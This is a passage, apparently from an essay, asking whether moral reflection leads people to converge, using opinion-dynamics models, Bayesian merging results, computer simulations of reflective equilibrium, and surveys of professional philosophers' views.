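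According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), opinions in this model settle if everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, and people have some attachment to their first opinions. Each final opinion is then a mix of everyone's first opinions, with fixed weights. In the two-person example, raising the neighbor's first opinion by d raises his final opinion by 0.53d and Marta's by 0.24d.

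In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, if something moves the neighbor's current opinion by d in round 50 but doesn't change his attachment to his first opinion, the effect eventually fades to zero. In DeGroot's model, the same disturbance would permanently move the consensus by d/3. So if people reflect in the way Friedkin and Johnsen describe, their upbringing has a lasting effect on their values, while accidents of later discussion have only a temporary one. An experimenter who disturbed only a late step would see the effect fade and might wrongly conclude that the starting point doesn't matter either.

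Researchers have used the model to estimate from experiments how open people are to one another's influence. For moral reflection over a lifetime, its most doubtful assumption is that people always stay anchored to their first opinions. Rawls called even the firmest convictions provisional, and someone who rejects the religion she grew up with may stop giving her first opinion any weight.

### Listening only to people who nearly agree

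In the bounded confidence model, which Krause introduced in 1997, people consider only opinions close enough to their own. Each person moves to the unweighted average of all opinions within a distance ε of theirs, including their own.

Suppose ε is 0.25, and Marta's neighbor, her sister and Marta start with opinions at 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The neighbor and Marta are too far apart to listen to each other, but the sister listens to both. After one round they are at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. All three are now within ε of each other, so in the next round they all meet at 0.25.

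If Marta starts at 0.51 instead, she is 0.26 from her sister, just too far for them to influence each other. Her sister and neighbor settle at 0.125, and Marta stays at 0.51. Raising Marta's starting opinion by 0.01 halves her sister's final opinion, and raising it by a millionth would do the same. But if Marta had started at 0.49, all three would have met at about 0.247, almost exactly where they met before. So most small changes have small effects, but a few, at the borders between basins, divide the group.

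Hegselmann and Krause show that such a split is always permanent. A group of two, three or four people reaches consensus exactly when no gap between neighboring opinions starts out larger than ε. Larger groups can split even without such a gap. If five people start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with ε = 1, they all end at 2. If a sixth joins them at 5, they split into two camps of three, at about 1.67 and 3.33. People at the extremes have others on only one side, so they move inward and gather into clusters. The clusters then pull people away from the middle until the gap there is larger than ε.

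Hegselmann and Krause simulated groups with 625 random opinions between 0 and 1. A single run with ε = 0.01 left 38 different opinions. The same start led to two camps with ε = 0.15 and to consensus with ε = 0.25. After many such runs, they described an orderly progression from many opinions to two camps to consensus. Two decades later, in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) wrote that they had missed a crucial feature. As ε grows, the transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", as Jan Lorenz had described in 2006, so a group in which everyone becomes slightly more open-minded may end up more divided.

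These transitions are so abrupt that rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can produce the wrong result, so Hegselmann recommends using exact fractions. Suppose three people start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with ε = 0.1. They should all end up at 0.3. But a typical program computes 0.4 − 0.3 as 0.10000000000000003, which is more than 0.1, so the third person stays at 0.4 forever.

"Chaotic" here describes how the outcome varies with ε. Small differences don't keep growing within a run, because every run stops. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) cites proofs that opinions settle in finite time and that the final camps are always more than ε apart. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) adds that a given set of starting opinions allows only finitely many kinds of process. Reflection that followed this rule would therefore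 have several endpoints, with abrupt borders between them.

The order of conversations can also decide the outcome. In a variant by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues, people meet in pairs and move towards each other if their opinions are close enough. Suppose each such pair settles on the midpoint of their opinions. If Marta's sister, at 0.25, talks to the neighbor first, the two of them settle at 0.125 and Marta stays at 0.5. If the sister talks to Marta first, those two settle at 0.375 and the neighbor stays at 0. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that when people adjust quickly, intermediate opinions disappear too soon and many people get stuck in extreme clusters.

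Moral communities could plausibly behave like this, since people often dismiss views far from their own without a hearing. But the model ignores how good an argument is. In it, nobody whose view is far from Marta's can change her mind, even with a good objection. Philosophers, however, often read their opponents with care, and many of Peter Singer's readers began by thinking that animals hardly mattered.

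### Learning from the same evidence

In averaging models, people are influenced only by each other's opinions, while in Bayesian models they respond to evidence. They begin with a prior, which gives a probability to every possibility, and revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule as they learn more. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two such people will come to agree if they see the same growing body of evidence and neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the two will eventually give similar probabilities to all future events, not just the next observation.

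QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* follows a skeptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. Before the first flip, the skeptic thinks there is an 11% chance of heads and the optimist 89%. After n flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by exactly 7/(n + 9), however the earlier flips landed. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts differed by about one percentage point after 600 flips. By then, the largest gap between the probabilities they assigned to any future event, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, had fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

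Unlike in DeGroot's model, the difference in starting opinions disappears here, because the evidence from the coin corrects both people's opinions. The evidence can't undo one kind of small change, which is lowering a tiny probability to zero. If Marta gives some hypothesis a probability of one in a million, enough evidence can convince her that it's true, but no amount can convince her neighbor if he gives it a probability of zero.

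According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), the condition about zeros is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, work out what happens when it partly fails. Suppose Marta's neighbor can learn from anything she can observe, but she gives 10% probability to possibilities to which he gives zero. She should then give 90% probability to their coming to agree and 10% to their disagreement becoming as large as possible.

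Such a disagreement can be hard to notice. Suppose the neighbor spreads his probability evenly over every possible bias of a coin, so that each single value gets zero, while Marta gives 10% to the coin's being exactly fair. If the coin is fair, then after many tosses both will give heads a probability of about one half. But Marta will be nearly certain that the coin is exactly fair, while the neighbor will still be certain that it isn't. Two moral theorists might similarly agree about every case they ever meet and still hold different theories.

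Limited evidence can move two people's opinions further apart even if neither person rules anything out. In another example from Nielsen and Stewart, two experts forecast an election between two parties. The first gives party A a 5/12 chance of winning and the second gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert had thought party A's nominee was weak and lowers the party's chance to 1/3, while the second had thought the nominee was strong and raises it to 2/3.

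Evidence increases disagreement about a claim if the person who was more confident in the claim thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true, and the other person thinks it is more likely if the claim is false. Evidence can even create disagreement between people who start out equally confident in a claim. Suppose Marta is 10% confident that a farm reform will pass, her neighbor is 90% confident, and someone tosses a fair coin. Both are 50% confident that the coin will land heads if the reform passes and tails if it doesn't. When the coin lands heads, Marta becomes 10% confident in this claim and her neighbor becomes 90% confident.

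In a well-known 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced of their original views. Ross and Craig Anderson later argued that no reasonable way of using evidence could produce this result. Nielsen and Stewart's examples show that this claim was too strong. They don't show that the participants were rational, since people may also read evidence carelessly when they would rather not believe it.

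The skeptic and the optimist converge because they agree about how likely heads would be for each possible bias of the coin. In ethics, people may not agree about how likely the evidence would be under each view. Marta, who feels horror in a slaughterhouse, may think this feeling is twice as likely if killing pigs is wrong than if it isn't. Her neighbor may think it is half as likely, because he believes that moral progress usually means overcoming disgust. If they start with even odds and update on ten such experiences as if they were independent, she reaches 1,024 to 1 that killing pigs is wrong and he reaches 1,024 to 1 that it isn't, and more evidence of the same kind moves them further apart.

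### Knowing what the other person thinks

Under Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, two people with the same prior but different evidence must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on.

The proof starts from the set of all situations that their common knowledge leaves open. Marta's probability for the event is the same in each of them, say 0.7, whatever private evidence she has. The shared prior must therefore give the event a probability of 0.7 over that whole set. The same reasoning applies to her neighbor's probability, so his must be 0.7 too.

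The theorem doesn't apply if the priors differ at all. If Marta starts at 0.50, her neighbor starts at 0.51, and neither has any evidence, they can tell each other their priors and still disagree forever. Street's Caligula differs from other people in what he values before he considers any evidence, so it is unclear what a common prior could mean for him and his victims.

Even where the theorem applies, people can agree on a poor answer. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, and Marta and her neighbor each secretly look at a different one. They want to know whether the coins match. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, and both know this. They agree, although they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw.

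### Merging whole sets of views

A single number is a crude description of someone's values. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez's theory of merging instead represents each person's views as a set of propositions, which an operator combines into a collective view. In 2002 they listed nine postulates for such an operator. For example, the result must be consistent and obey any outside constraints. If everyone's views are consistent with each other and with the constraints, the result must combine them all. When merging two people's views, the operator must not favor either person. If two groups accept some of the same options, the merged group must accept exactly those options.

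The postulates still allow different answers. Suppose two people support bans on cages, painful mutilations and live exports, and a third opposes all three bans. The distance between a person's view and a possible result is the number of bans on which they differ. One operator selects the result with the smallest total distance. Another makes the largest distance as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Konieczny and Pino Pérez showed that both operators satisfy all nine postulates.

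| Possible result | Distances from the three people | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bans | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Any two bans | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Any one ban | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2 |
| No bans | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 3 |

The first operator selects all three bans, as a majority vote would. The second selects exactly two bans, a view that none of the three people holds, and leaves open which two. If one of the two supporters changes her mind about live exports, both operators select the bans on cages and mutilations. This small change in one person's views changes the result under both operators and, in this case, makes them agree.

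Merging happens in one step and doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The postulates don't settle whether to protect the majority or the person who loses most, so anyone who uses merging to combine a group's idealized values has to make that moral choice first.

### Agreement and correctness

Marta and her neighbor agree on 2/3 because of their starting opinions and their trust in each other. They would agree on 2/3 just as quickly if the true moral weight of a pig's suffering were 0.1. Neither DeGroot's rule nor the bounded confidence rule includes anything that represents the truth, so reaching consensus under either rule can't be evidence that the consensus is true. The starting opinions might be good evidence if people formed them independently, as in the measurements of the speed of light, but agreeing afterward adds no further evidence.

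An experiment with factual questions suggests that discussion can make a consensus look better than it is. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 Swiss students to estimate quantities such as population densities and crime figures, then let them revise their estimates after learning what others had said. The estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate. If the question had been a moral one, with no answer to look up, people might well have mistaken the narrower range for progress.

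Agreement is better evidence that a group is right if the truth also influences its members directly. Hegselmann and Krause studied groups in which some members, the truth seekers, combine the usual average of nearby opinions with a pull towards the truth. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves that all the truth seekers reach the truth, as long as everyone always gives some minimum weight to nearby opinions. Without truth seekers, opinions still settle, but nothing draws them towards the truth.

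Changing the starting opinions affects the two kinds of agreement differently. Suppose that after each round of averaging, Marta and her neighbor also move 5% of the way towards a value T. They now end at T wherever they start, and after 100 rounds, a change of d in the neighbor's starting opinion shifts their shared view by only about 0.002d, compared with 0.33d under plain averaging. An experimenter could therefore restart a group from different opinions and see whether its consensus moves. If it does, the consensus depends at least partly on the starting opinions. If it doesn't, something is pulling the group towards one value, but the test can't show whether that value is the truth or a shared prejudice.

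## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

In the models of groups, people change their opinions because they learn what others think. Marta can also reflect alone, adjusting her principles and her judgments about cases until they fit together. This method is called reflective equilibrium. Since the 1970s, critics have objected that it would lead different people to different views, which would make the fit between someone's views a poor reason to accept them. Philosophers call this the no-convergence objection. Its extreme form is that "anything goes", because almost any belief could belong to somebody's equilibrium.

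Some critics, starting with Peter Singer in 1974, think that reflective equilibrium requires so little change that people's initial differences survive it. Others argue that even one starting point can lead to several endpoints. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) gives the logical form of such a case. Suppose Marta believes that pigs suffer as much as dogs, that farming them is wrong if they do, and that farming them isn't wrong. She can remove the contradiction by giving up any one of these beliefs, and consistency alone doesn't determine which.

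Neither side could test its claims while reflective equilibrium was only roughly described. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into rules that a computer can follow.

### Scoring how well views fit

In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with a fixed set of valid arguments that link them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a set of principles that she picks from the same list. The commitments may contradict each other indirectly, but the theory has to be consistent with all the arguments. A score measures how good the whole combination is:

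score = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1, and each quality has its own measure:

- Account is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. She loses a point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 of a point for each implication that she hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity is high if the theory has few principles and many implications. It equals 1 − ((principles − 1) ÷ implications)², where each principle counts among its own implications.
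- Faithfulness is how much of her starting point survives. She loses a point for each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed, but new commitments cost nothing.

Account and faithfulness both equal 1 − (points lost ÷ number of sentences)². The person first chooses the theory that scores best with her present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The result is a full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and her theory implies all her commitments and nothing else.

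Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

1. A judge may not save five hostages from rioters by having an innocent person convicted and put to death.
2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five workmen.
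4. One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. Suppose Marta starts by accepting the first three and has no view about the fourth. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Two theories do best in the first step:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
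|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4 alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |

The single principle wins although it contradicts one of her judgments, because it is much simpler. She then reconsiders her commitments. She scores 0.966 if she accepts sentence 4 but still thinks the bystander may divert the trolley, and 0.994 if she also changes her mind about the trolley, so she does both. After that she can't improve anything, and she is in full equilibrium.

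Her endpoint depends on the weights. Freivogel also ran simulations with weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which favor faithfulness over simplicity. With these weights, Marta keeps all three of her original judgments, uses them as her theory and rejects sentence 4. This endpoint scores 0.975, slightly higher than the other's 0.9725. Two people could therefore start with the same judgments, know the same arguments and disagree forever about the trolley, because one cares more about simplicity in a theory.

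### Ties and late arrivals

The same start can also lead to two endpoints when the weights stay fixed. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, with the letters changed, principle P implies A, B and C but contradicts D, while principle Q implies C, D and E but contradicts B. Someone who starts by accepting A, B, C, D and E has equally good reasons to build a theory around either principle, so she chooses at random. In the run they describe, she adopts Q together with A, adjusts her commitments to fit, and then drops A because Q alone is simpler. If she had chosen the other principle, she would have ended with P. The two endpoints agree about C but contradict each other about P, Q, B and D.

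If she starts by rejecting D, there is no tie and she ends with P. Her original starting point was on the border between two basins, so a coin toss could decide the outcome.

Freivogel measured how often this happens. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences, and ran each set from two random starting points. When a run reached a tie, he followed every branch. Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to only one. He excluded the other starts because critics need to show that people can disagree after reflecting well, not after getting stuck. The results therefore cover only about half of the starts.

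The simulations bear on the objection that reflective equilibrium is path dependent, meaning that its result depends on the order of the steps or on arbitrary choices between permissible repairs. Freivogel reports that Daniel Bonevac argued this in 2004 and Tristram McPherson in 2015. In *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*, McPherson concludes that "nothing even minimally determinate" counts as someone's psychology in wide reflective equilibrium.

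The simulations suggest that this is too strong for arbitrary choices. Scoring leaves few ties, and most starting points that reached a full equilibrium had only one. Even starting points with several endpoints usually left something settled. In a further set of 30,879 runs, there were only eight where the endpoints from a single starting point, taken together, accepted every sentence and its negation. But these results depend on precise numerical weights, which no real person has.

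The simulation doesn't test the objection about order, because the agent compares every possible theory at once, so it makes no difference which one occurs to her first. Order matters again if she can learn of a principle late. Suppose a fifth sentence, "One may redirect an existing danger but not create a new one", implies sentences 1, 2 and 3. If Marta knows this principle from the beginning, she adopts it, keeps all her judgments and gets a perfect score of 1. If she learns of it only after settling on sentence 4, she rejects it because it now contradicts two of her commitments, and her score stays at 0.996. She would do better by changing her theory and her commitments together, but she changes them in turn, and neither change alone is an improvement.

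### Many starts and fewer endpoints

Different starting points usually led to different endpoints. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs of starting points in which each had exactly one endpoint, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both led to the same endpoint.

A looser test is whether the two people's views are compatible, meaning that someone could accept both sets without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people reached full equilibrium, reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%. Of the pairs that were compatible at the start, 83% remained so. The rest became incompatible because any theory that covered both people's starting views was too complicated, and each person chose a simpler one that contradicted the other's.

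The rise from 7% to 31% overstates how much people's views converged. In this test, a person with contradictory views counts as incompatible with everyone, and many of the random starting positions contained contradictions. Removing the contradictions can make two people compatible even if neither has moved towards the other's views.

Freivogel then took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starts for each. In the median case, 870 starts reached full equilibrium, and they ended at only 22 different points. This counts strongly against the suspicion that the method yields about as many endpoints as starting points. Some endpoints were also reached from many more starts than others. In one set of arguments, 1,143 starts led to 22 endpoints, an average of at least 52 starts per endpoint, but the median endpoint was reached from only 23, so a few must have been reached from far more.

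Some of this narrowing follows from the definition of a full equilibrium, which has to be consistent and include everything it implies. The trolley example has 80 possible starts, but only 35 sets of views meet those two conditions. The rest of the narrowing comes from the score.

In all 30 sets of arguments, each sentence was still part of at least one of the remaining equilibria, and so was its negation. No claim was therefore one that everyone would accept after reflecting. However, the simulations started from every combination of views that avoids flat contradiction, no matter how strange. If real people start with much more similar views, they may all begin in a few neighboring basins.

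Freivogel replies that people who discover they have reached very different equilibria should become suspicious and reflect further. That seems sensible, but his agents never meet, so the simulations can't show whether such reflection would lead them to agree.

### How small differences at the start affect the end

Freivogel comes closest in this work to testing sensitivity, with a plot of how similar two people were at the end against how similar they were at the start. Two people who accept the same sentences have a similarity of 1. A sentence that one accepts and the other rejects counts twice as much toward their difference as a sentence on which only one has a view.

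In the simulations, people who began closer together also tended to end closer together. The average similarity between pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.57, so reflection removed about a fifth of the average difference. A single endpoint would have brought every pair to a similarity of 1, however far apart they began. If tiny differences had grown until they filled the space of possible views, final similarity would have had little to do with initial similarity.

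Several basins would produce this pattern, because most close pairs would start in the same basin, while a few would start on opposite sides of a border and end far apart. Chaos would have flattened the relationship. But the plot records only the beginning and end of each run, and the smallest possible difference is already large. If two people otherwise agree, but one has a view on a single sentence and the other has none, their similarity is only 0.93. These runs therefore can't show what happens to a difference of one part in a million.

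The amount of agreement depended heavily on the weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Starts with one endpoint | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible pairs, before and after | Average similarity, before and after | Median number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 | 22 |
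| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 | 55 |

Freivogel thinks systematicity explains why the model increases agreement. Few theories are both simple and broad, so people who insist on such a theory have fewer possible endpoints. When systematicity had little weight and faithfulness had a lot, people's views hardly became more similar.

So the simulations support convergence mainly for people who want a simple theory and are willing to give up some of their convictions to get one. For everyone else, critics are largely right that initial differences survive reflection. The simulations also compared only pairs with the same weights. Real people disagree about how much simplicity matters, and the trolley example shows that this disagreement alone can lead them to different views.

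### Meeting one case at a time

Philosophers rarely have every sentence in front of them from the start. They think of a new case, find that it conflicts with their principle, and decide what to do about it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled this piecemeal process and found much less agreement.

In their model, a case has five yes-or-no features, which makes 32 possible cases. A rule has a central case and covers every case that differs from it in at most a set number of features, called the tolerance. There are 128 nontrivial rules, and each defines one possible equilibrium. Two people who each picked an equilibrium at random would agree less than 1% of the time.

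Suppose Marta judges farms by whether their pigs go outdoors, have company, live without pain, live for several years and die calmly. Her standard is a farm with all five features, and she accepts any farm that lacks at most one. She then visits a farm where the pigs stay indoors and die young but have the other three, and she feels that it is acceptable. She can settle the conflict in several ways, and her choice affects how she judges the next farm, where the pigs stay indoors and have no company:

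| What she does | Her rule afterward | Her verdict on the next farm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores her intuition | All five features, at most one difference | Unacceptable |
| Becomes more tolerant | All five features, at most two differences | Acceptable |
| Takes an indoor farm as her standard | The same as before except indoors, at most one difference | Acceptable |
| Takes a farm with short lives as her standard | The same as before except short lives, at most one difference | Unacceptable |

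She can also postpone the case. If it conflicts with her rule again when she returns to it, she drops the intuition. She never reconsiders a case she has already accepted or rejected, and any new rule has to fit those earlier verdicts. This guarantees that she reaches an equilibrium.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten such people, who reflected separately. When the members of a group started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they all started with the same rule, they diverged less, but the divergence grew as they had intuitions about more of the cases. Each additional intuition can conflict with the rule, and two people can resolve that conflict differently.

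People who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than people who usually changed their central case, because the central case can change in more ways. Some of that agreement was worthless, though, because a person who began with a strict rule and met a series of cases she wanted to reject could tighten the rule until she accepted nothing.

The groups came close to full agreement only when their members started with the same rule, met the cases in the same order, had intuitions about the same number of cases, agreed on which features mattered most, and had the same habits for settling conflicts. Even then agreement wasn't certain, because the habits were only tendencies. A member who is 94% likely to change her central case will occasionally do something else, and these small random departures were enough to lead members to different rules. In most runs, the members' final rules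 did not substantially overlap.

Other runs used more orderly intuitions, where a case could seem acceptable only if it had a certain key feature, and unacceptable only if it lacked that feature. This led to fewer equilibria when people had intuitions about few of the cases, but made no noticeable difference once they had intuitions about more than a tenth of them.

These results support the part of the path-dependence objection that Freivogel's model couldn't test. Where a person ends up depends on the order of cases and on how they happen to settle each conflict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people should find agreement even harder, because the model was designed to favor success. That is true for reaching some equilibrium, but it is much less clear for different people reaching the same one. The model never lets anyone revisit an earlier verdict, which makes the effects of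 early chance differences permanent, while real people can go back and take the cases in a different order.

People in the model also have no reason to prefer one rule to another, since all 128 are equally simple. In Freivogel's simulations, the search for a simple theory brought people's views closer together. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Fitting rules to cases isn't enough to produce agreement, but a shared preference for simple theories can produce some.

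### Longer lists and agreement on a single policy

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants, using lists of 12 to 18 sentences and many combinations of weights. The behavior of all four depended crucially on details such as the weights and the length of the list, so they drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform. Full equilibria were fairly rare. They measured how well individual runs did, such as whether a run removed contradictions, rather than whether different starting points led to the same endpoint.

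One of their mathematical results bears on convergence. In two of the variants, account and faithfulness fall in direct proportion to the points lost, instead of with the square. According to the *Summary* chapter of the report, the results in these variants change sharply at the point where account and faithfulness have equal weight. If account has more weight, people at the endpoint always have a theory that matches their commitments exactly. If faithfulness has more weight, they never give up an initial commitment, so two people who begin by contradicting each other will still do so at the end, whatever the arguments are. A slight change in how much someone values her initial commitments can therefore determine whether she and her opponents could ever agree.

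People may also not need to agree on everything. John Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral doctrines accept the same conception of justice, each for their own reasons. According to the research project's page, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Richard Lohse ran simulations to find out when such a consensus is possible or likely. In a 2024 study, he gave each simulated society four rival doctrines, one political conception and twelve everyday moral judgments. The citizens started with random views about the everyday judgments and revised their views one sentence at a time.

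Across 70,000 runs, citizens accepted the political conception about 35% of the time. The figure rose to about 75% when all four doctrines implied the conception, and fell to zero when all four contradicted it or none had any connection with it. The result for unconnected doctrines follows from the setup, because the citizens started with no political opinions and had no other reason to adopt the conception. They also had no rival conception to choose.

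Lohse's results show people agreeing about one thing while differing about the theory behind it. But even 75% is well short of a consensus. If ten citizens each had an independent 75% chance of accepting the conception, all ten would accept it only about 5% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because citizens of one society share the same arguments and so their chances aren't independent.

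### Runs that have to stop

The simulations fit a picture of several basins much better than one of a single basin. Freivogel's agents go from hundreds of starts to a couple of dozen endpoints, and most of the starts that reach equilibrium lead to just one endpoint each. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents are scattered more widely, but each also settles.

The simulations were bound to stop. Beisbart, Betz and Brun proved that every run of their model stops, because the list of sentences is finite and the score never falls. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents consider each of the 32 cases at most twice. No simulated agent in either model can invent a concept, hear an argument that wasn't on the list, or come to care less about simplicity. Such changes might keep a real person's values drifting, so the lack of drift in the simulations is no evidence that real people's values wouldn't drift.

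The runs are also too small and too short to provide much evidence about chaos. If two people differ about one sentence in seven, that difference can double fewer than three times before they differ about everything. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe step by step, the last change came at step four. Over so few steps, exponential growth in a difference looks the same as a single jump across a border between basins.

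Longer lists of sentences would help, but they quickly become unmanageable. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of a famous article on the trolley problem that needs 25 sentences. The original model would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every step. Agents that change one sentence at a time, like Lohse's, could handle far more sentences. An experimenter could start two such agents with commitments that differ in one sentence, give both the same new arguments along the way, and record how far apart their commitments are after every step.

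## What predicts the views of professional philosophers

The simulated reasoners settle within a few steps, on lists of a few sentences. Many professional philosophers have spent decades examining their views. They know the standard objections, and their colleagues are quick to point out contradictions. If reflection brought people to the same values within a working lifetime, philosophers should agree about a great deal by now. Where they disagree, knowing what predicts each person's view helps explain why. If two philosophers would have swapped opinions by swapping graduate schools, their reflection has so far been path dependent.

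### How far philosophers agree

David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed professional philosophers twice. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013) reports their 2009 survey of 99 leading departments, in which 931 of 1,972 faculty members (47%) answered 30 questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports a larger survey from 2020, for which they invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) answered at least 50 of the 100 questions. About 80% of these respondents called themselves analytic philosophers, so the results mostly describe one tradition.

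One question asked philosophers to choose between consequentialism and two rivals. Deontologists think that duties can forbid an act even if it would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from what makes someone a good person. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers agree, if each of them picked one of the listed answers:

| Question in 2020 | Answers | Chance that two agree | Chance if the answers were evenly split |
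|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theory | Virtue ethics 25%, consequentialism 21%, deontology 20% | 34% | 33% |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 48%, only products such as milk 27%, neither 18% | 39% | 33% |
| Moral realism | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% | 58% | 50% |
| Pushing the man in the footbridge case | Don't push 56%, push 22% | 60% | 50% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75%, permissible 18% | 69% | 50% |

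Philosophers agree on moral theory about as often as they would if they chose their answers at random. Most accept moral realism, but realists disagree about whether moral facts are natural facts. Philosophers agree more about capital punishment, but they may have agreed about it before they studied philosophy. In a separate sample of professional philosophers, 84% placed themselves left of center.

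If reflection had only a few endpoints and most philosophers had reached one, their answers should fall into a few common combinations. Some answers do go together; consequentialists, for example, are more willing to push the man off the footbridge. But Bourget and Chalmers found only small clusters of related views, and ten answers chosen for how well they predicted the rest accounted for just 12% of the variation. This is weak evidence against reflection usually leading to one of a few endpoints, because many of the questions, such as those about time travel and ethics, have little to do with each other.

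### Eleven more years of reflection

Some philosophers answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, which makes it possible to check whether their views moved closer together. The published percentages imply that there were 337 of them. Between the two surveys, the share of this group who favored consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, and the share who favored deontology fell from 22.8% to 20.8%. Virtue ethics rose from 16.0% to 18.7%, and the rest gave other answers. Among those who chose one of the three theories, the chance that two randomly chosen people agreed fell from 35% to 34%. On moral realism, the chance of agreement rose from 54% to 56%.

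Most of the changes in this group were smaller than two percentage points, and Bourget and Chalmers take this as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. But these are net changes. If thirty people had abandoned realism and thirty others had adopted it, the totals would be the same as if nobody had switched. Measuring how stable individuals' views are would require counting the people who switched in each direction.

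The largest change was on the trolley problem. Among those who took a side, the share who said that one should divert the trolley fell from 92% in 2009 to 86% in 2020. This could be a result of reflection or an order effect. The 2020 survey added a question about the footbridge case, and respondents who saw it before the switch case were less likely to divert the trolley (78%, against 89% of the others). One table in the paper reverses these two figures, but the text and a more detailed table support this reading. If half the group saw the footbridge case first, that alone would lower the total by about six points, enough to account for the whole change.

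Order effects this strong seem to be rare. Bourget and Chalmers chose nine other pairs of related questions in advance, such as theism and the apparent fine-tuning of the universe, and found no significant order effect in any pair after correcting for the number of tests. They then checked every possible pair, making 9,900 comparisons, and found only one more effect that was unlikely to be due to chance. So the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found with moral scenarios may not extend to most of philosophers' settled opinions. However, changing the order of two survey questions is a much smaller disturbance than changing the order in which someone reads books over ten years.

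The profession's views can also change without anyone changing their mind. In the departments that Bourget and Chalmers compared, belief in a priori knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience, rose from 71% to 75%. Among the people who answered both times, it fell from 74% to 72%. Younger philosophers who had joined in the meantime probably account for much of the difference. Anyone who looked only at the totals could mistake the effect of turnover for a result of reflection.

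### Whether specialists agree more

If more thought about a question brings agreement, specialists should agree more than other philosophers, and sometimes they do. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to what it expected you to choose, and you must decide whether to take both or only one. Of the decision theorists who took a side in the 2020 survey, 77% would take both boxes, compared with 54% of other philosophers. Specialists agree only slightly more on moral theory. In the 2009 survey, half of the normative ethicists who chose a theory favored deontology, compared with 36% of non-specialists. Two of these ethicists picked at random would agree 39% of the time, compared with 34% for two non-specialists.

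On some other questions, specialists are more divided. In 2009, philosophers of science split almost evenly over whether laws of nature are just regularities in what happens, a view that only 28% of other philosophers accepted. Bourget and Chalmers also found that specialists were slightly more likely than non-specialists to reject the choice between the answers offered (15.4% against 12.2%). People who know a question well may think that it treats two separate issues as one.

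When specialists agree, it may be more because of who chose the subject than because of what they learned. In a 2020 survey, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Some may have been persuaded by the arguments, but many probably took up the subject because they already believed in God. Similarly, students who found it obvious that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem may have been more likely to become decision theorists. The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't record what specialists believed before they specialized.

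### Cohen at Oxford

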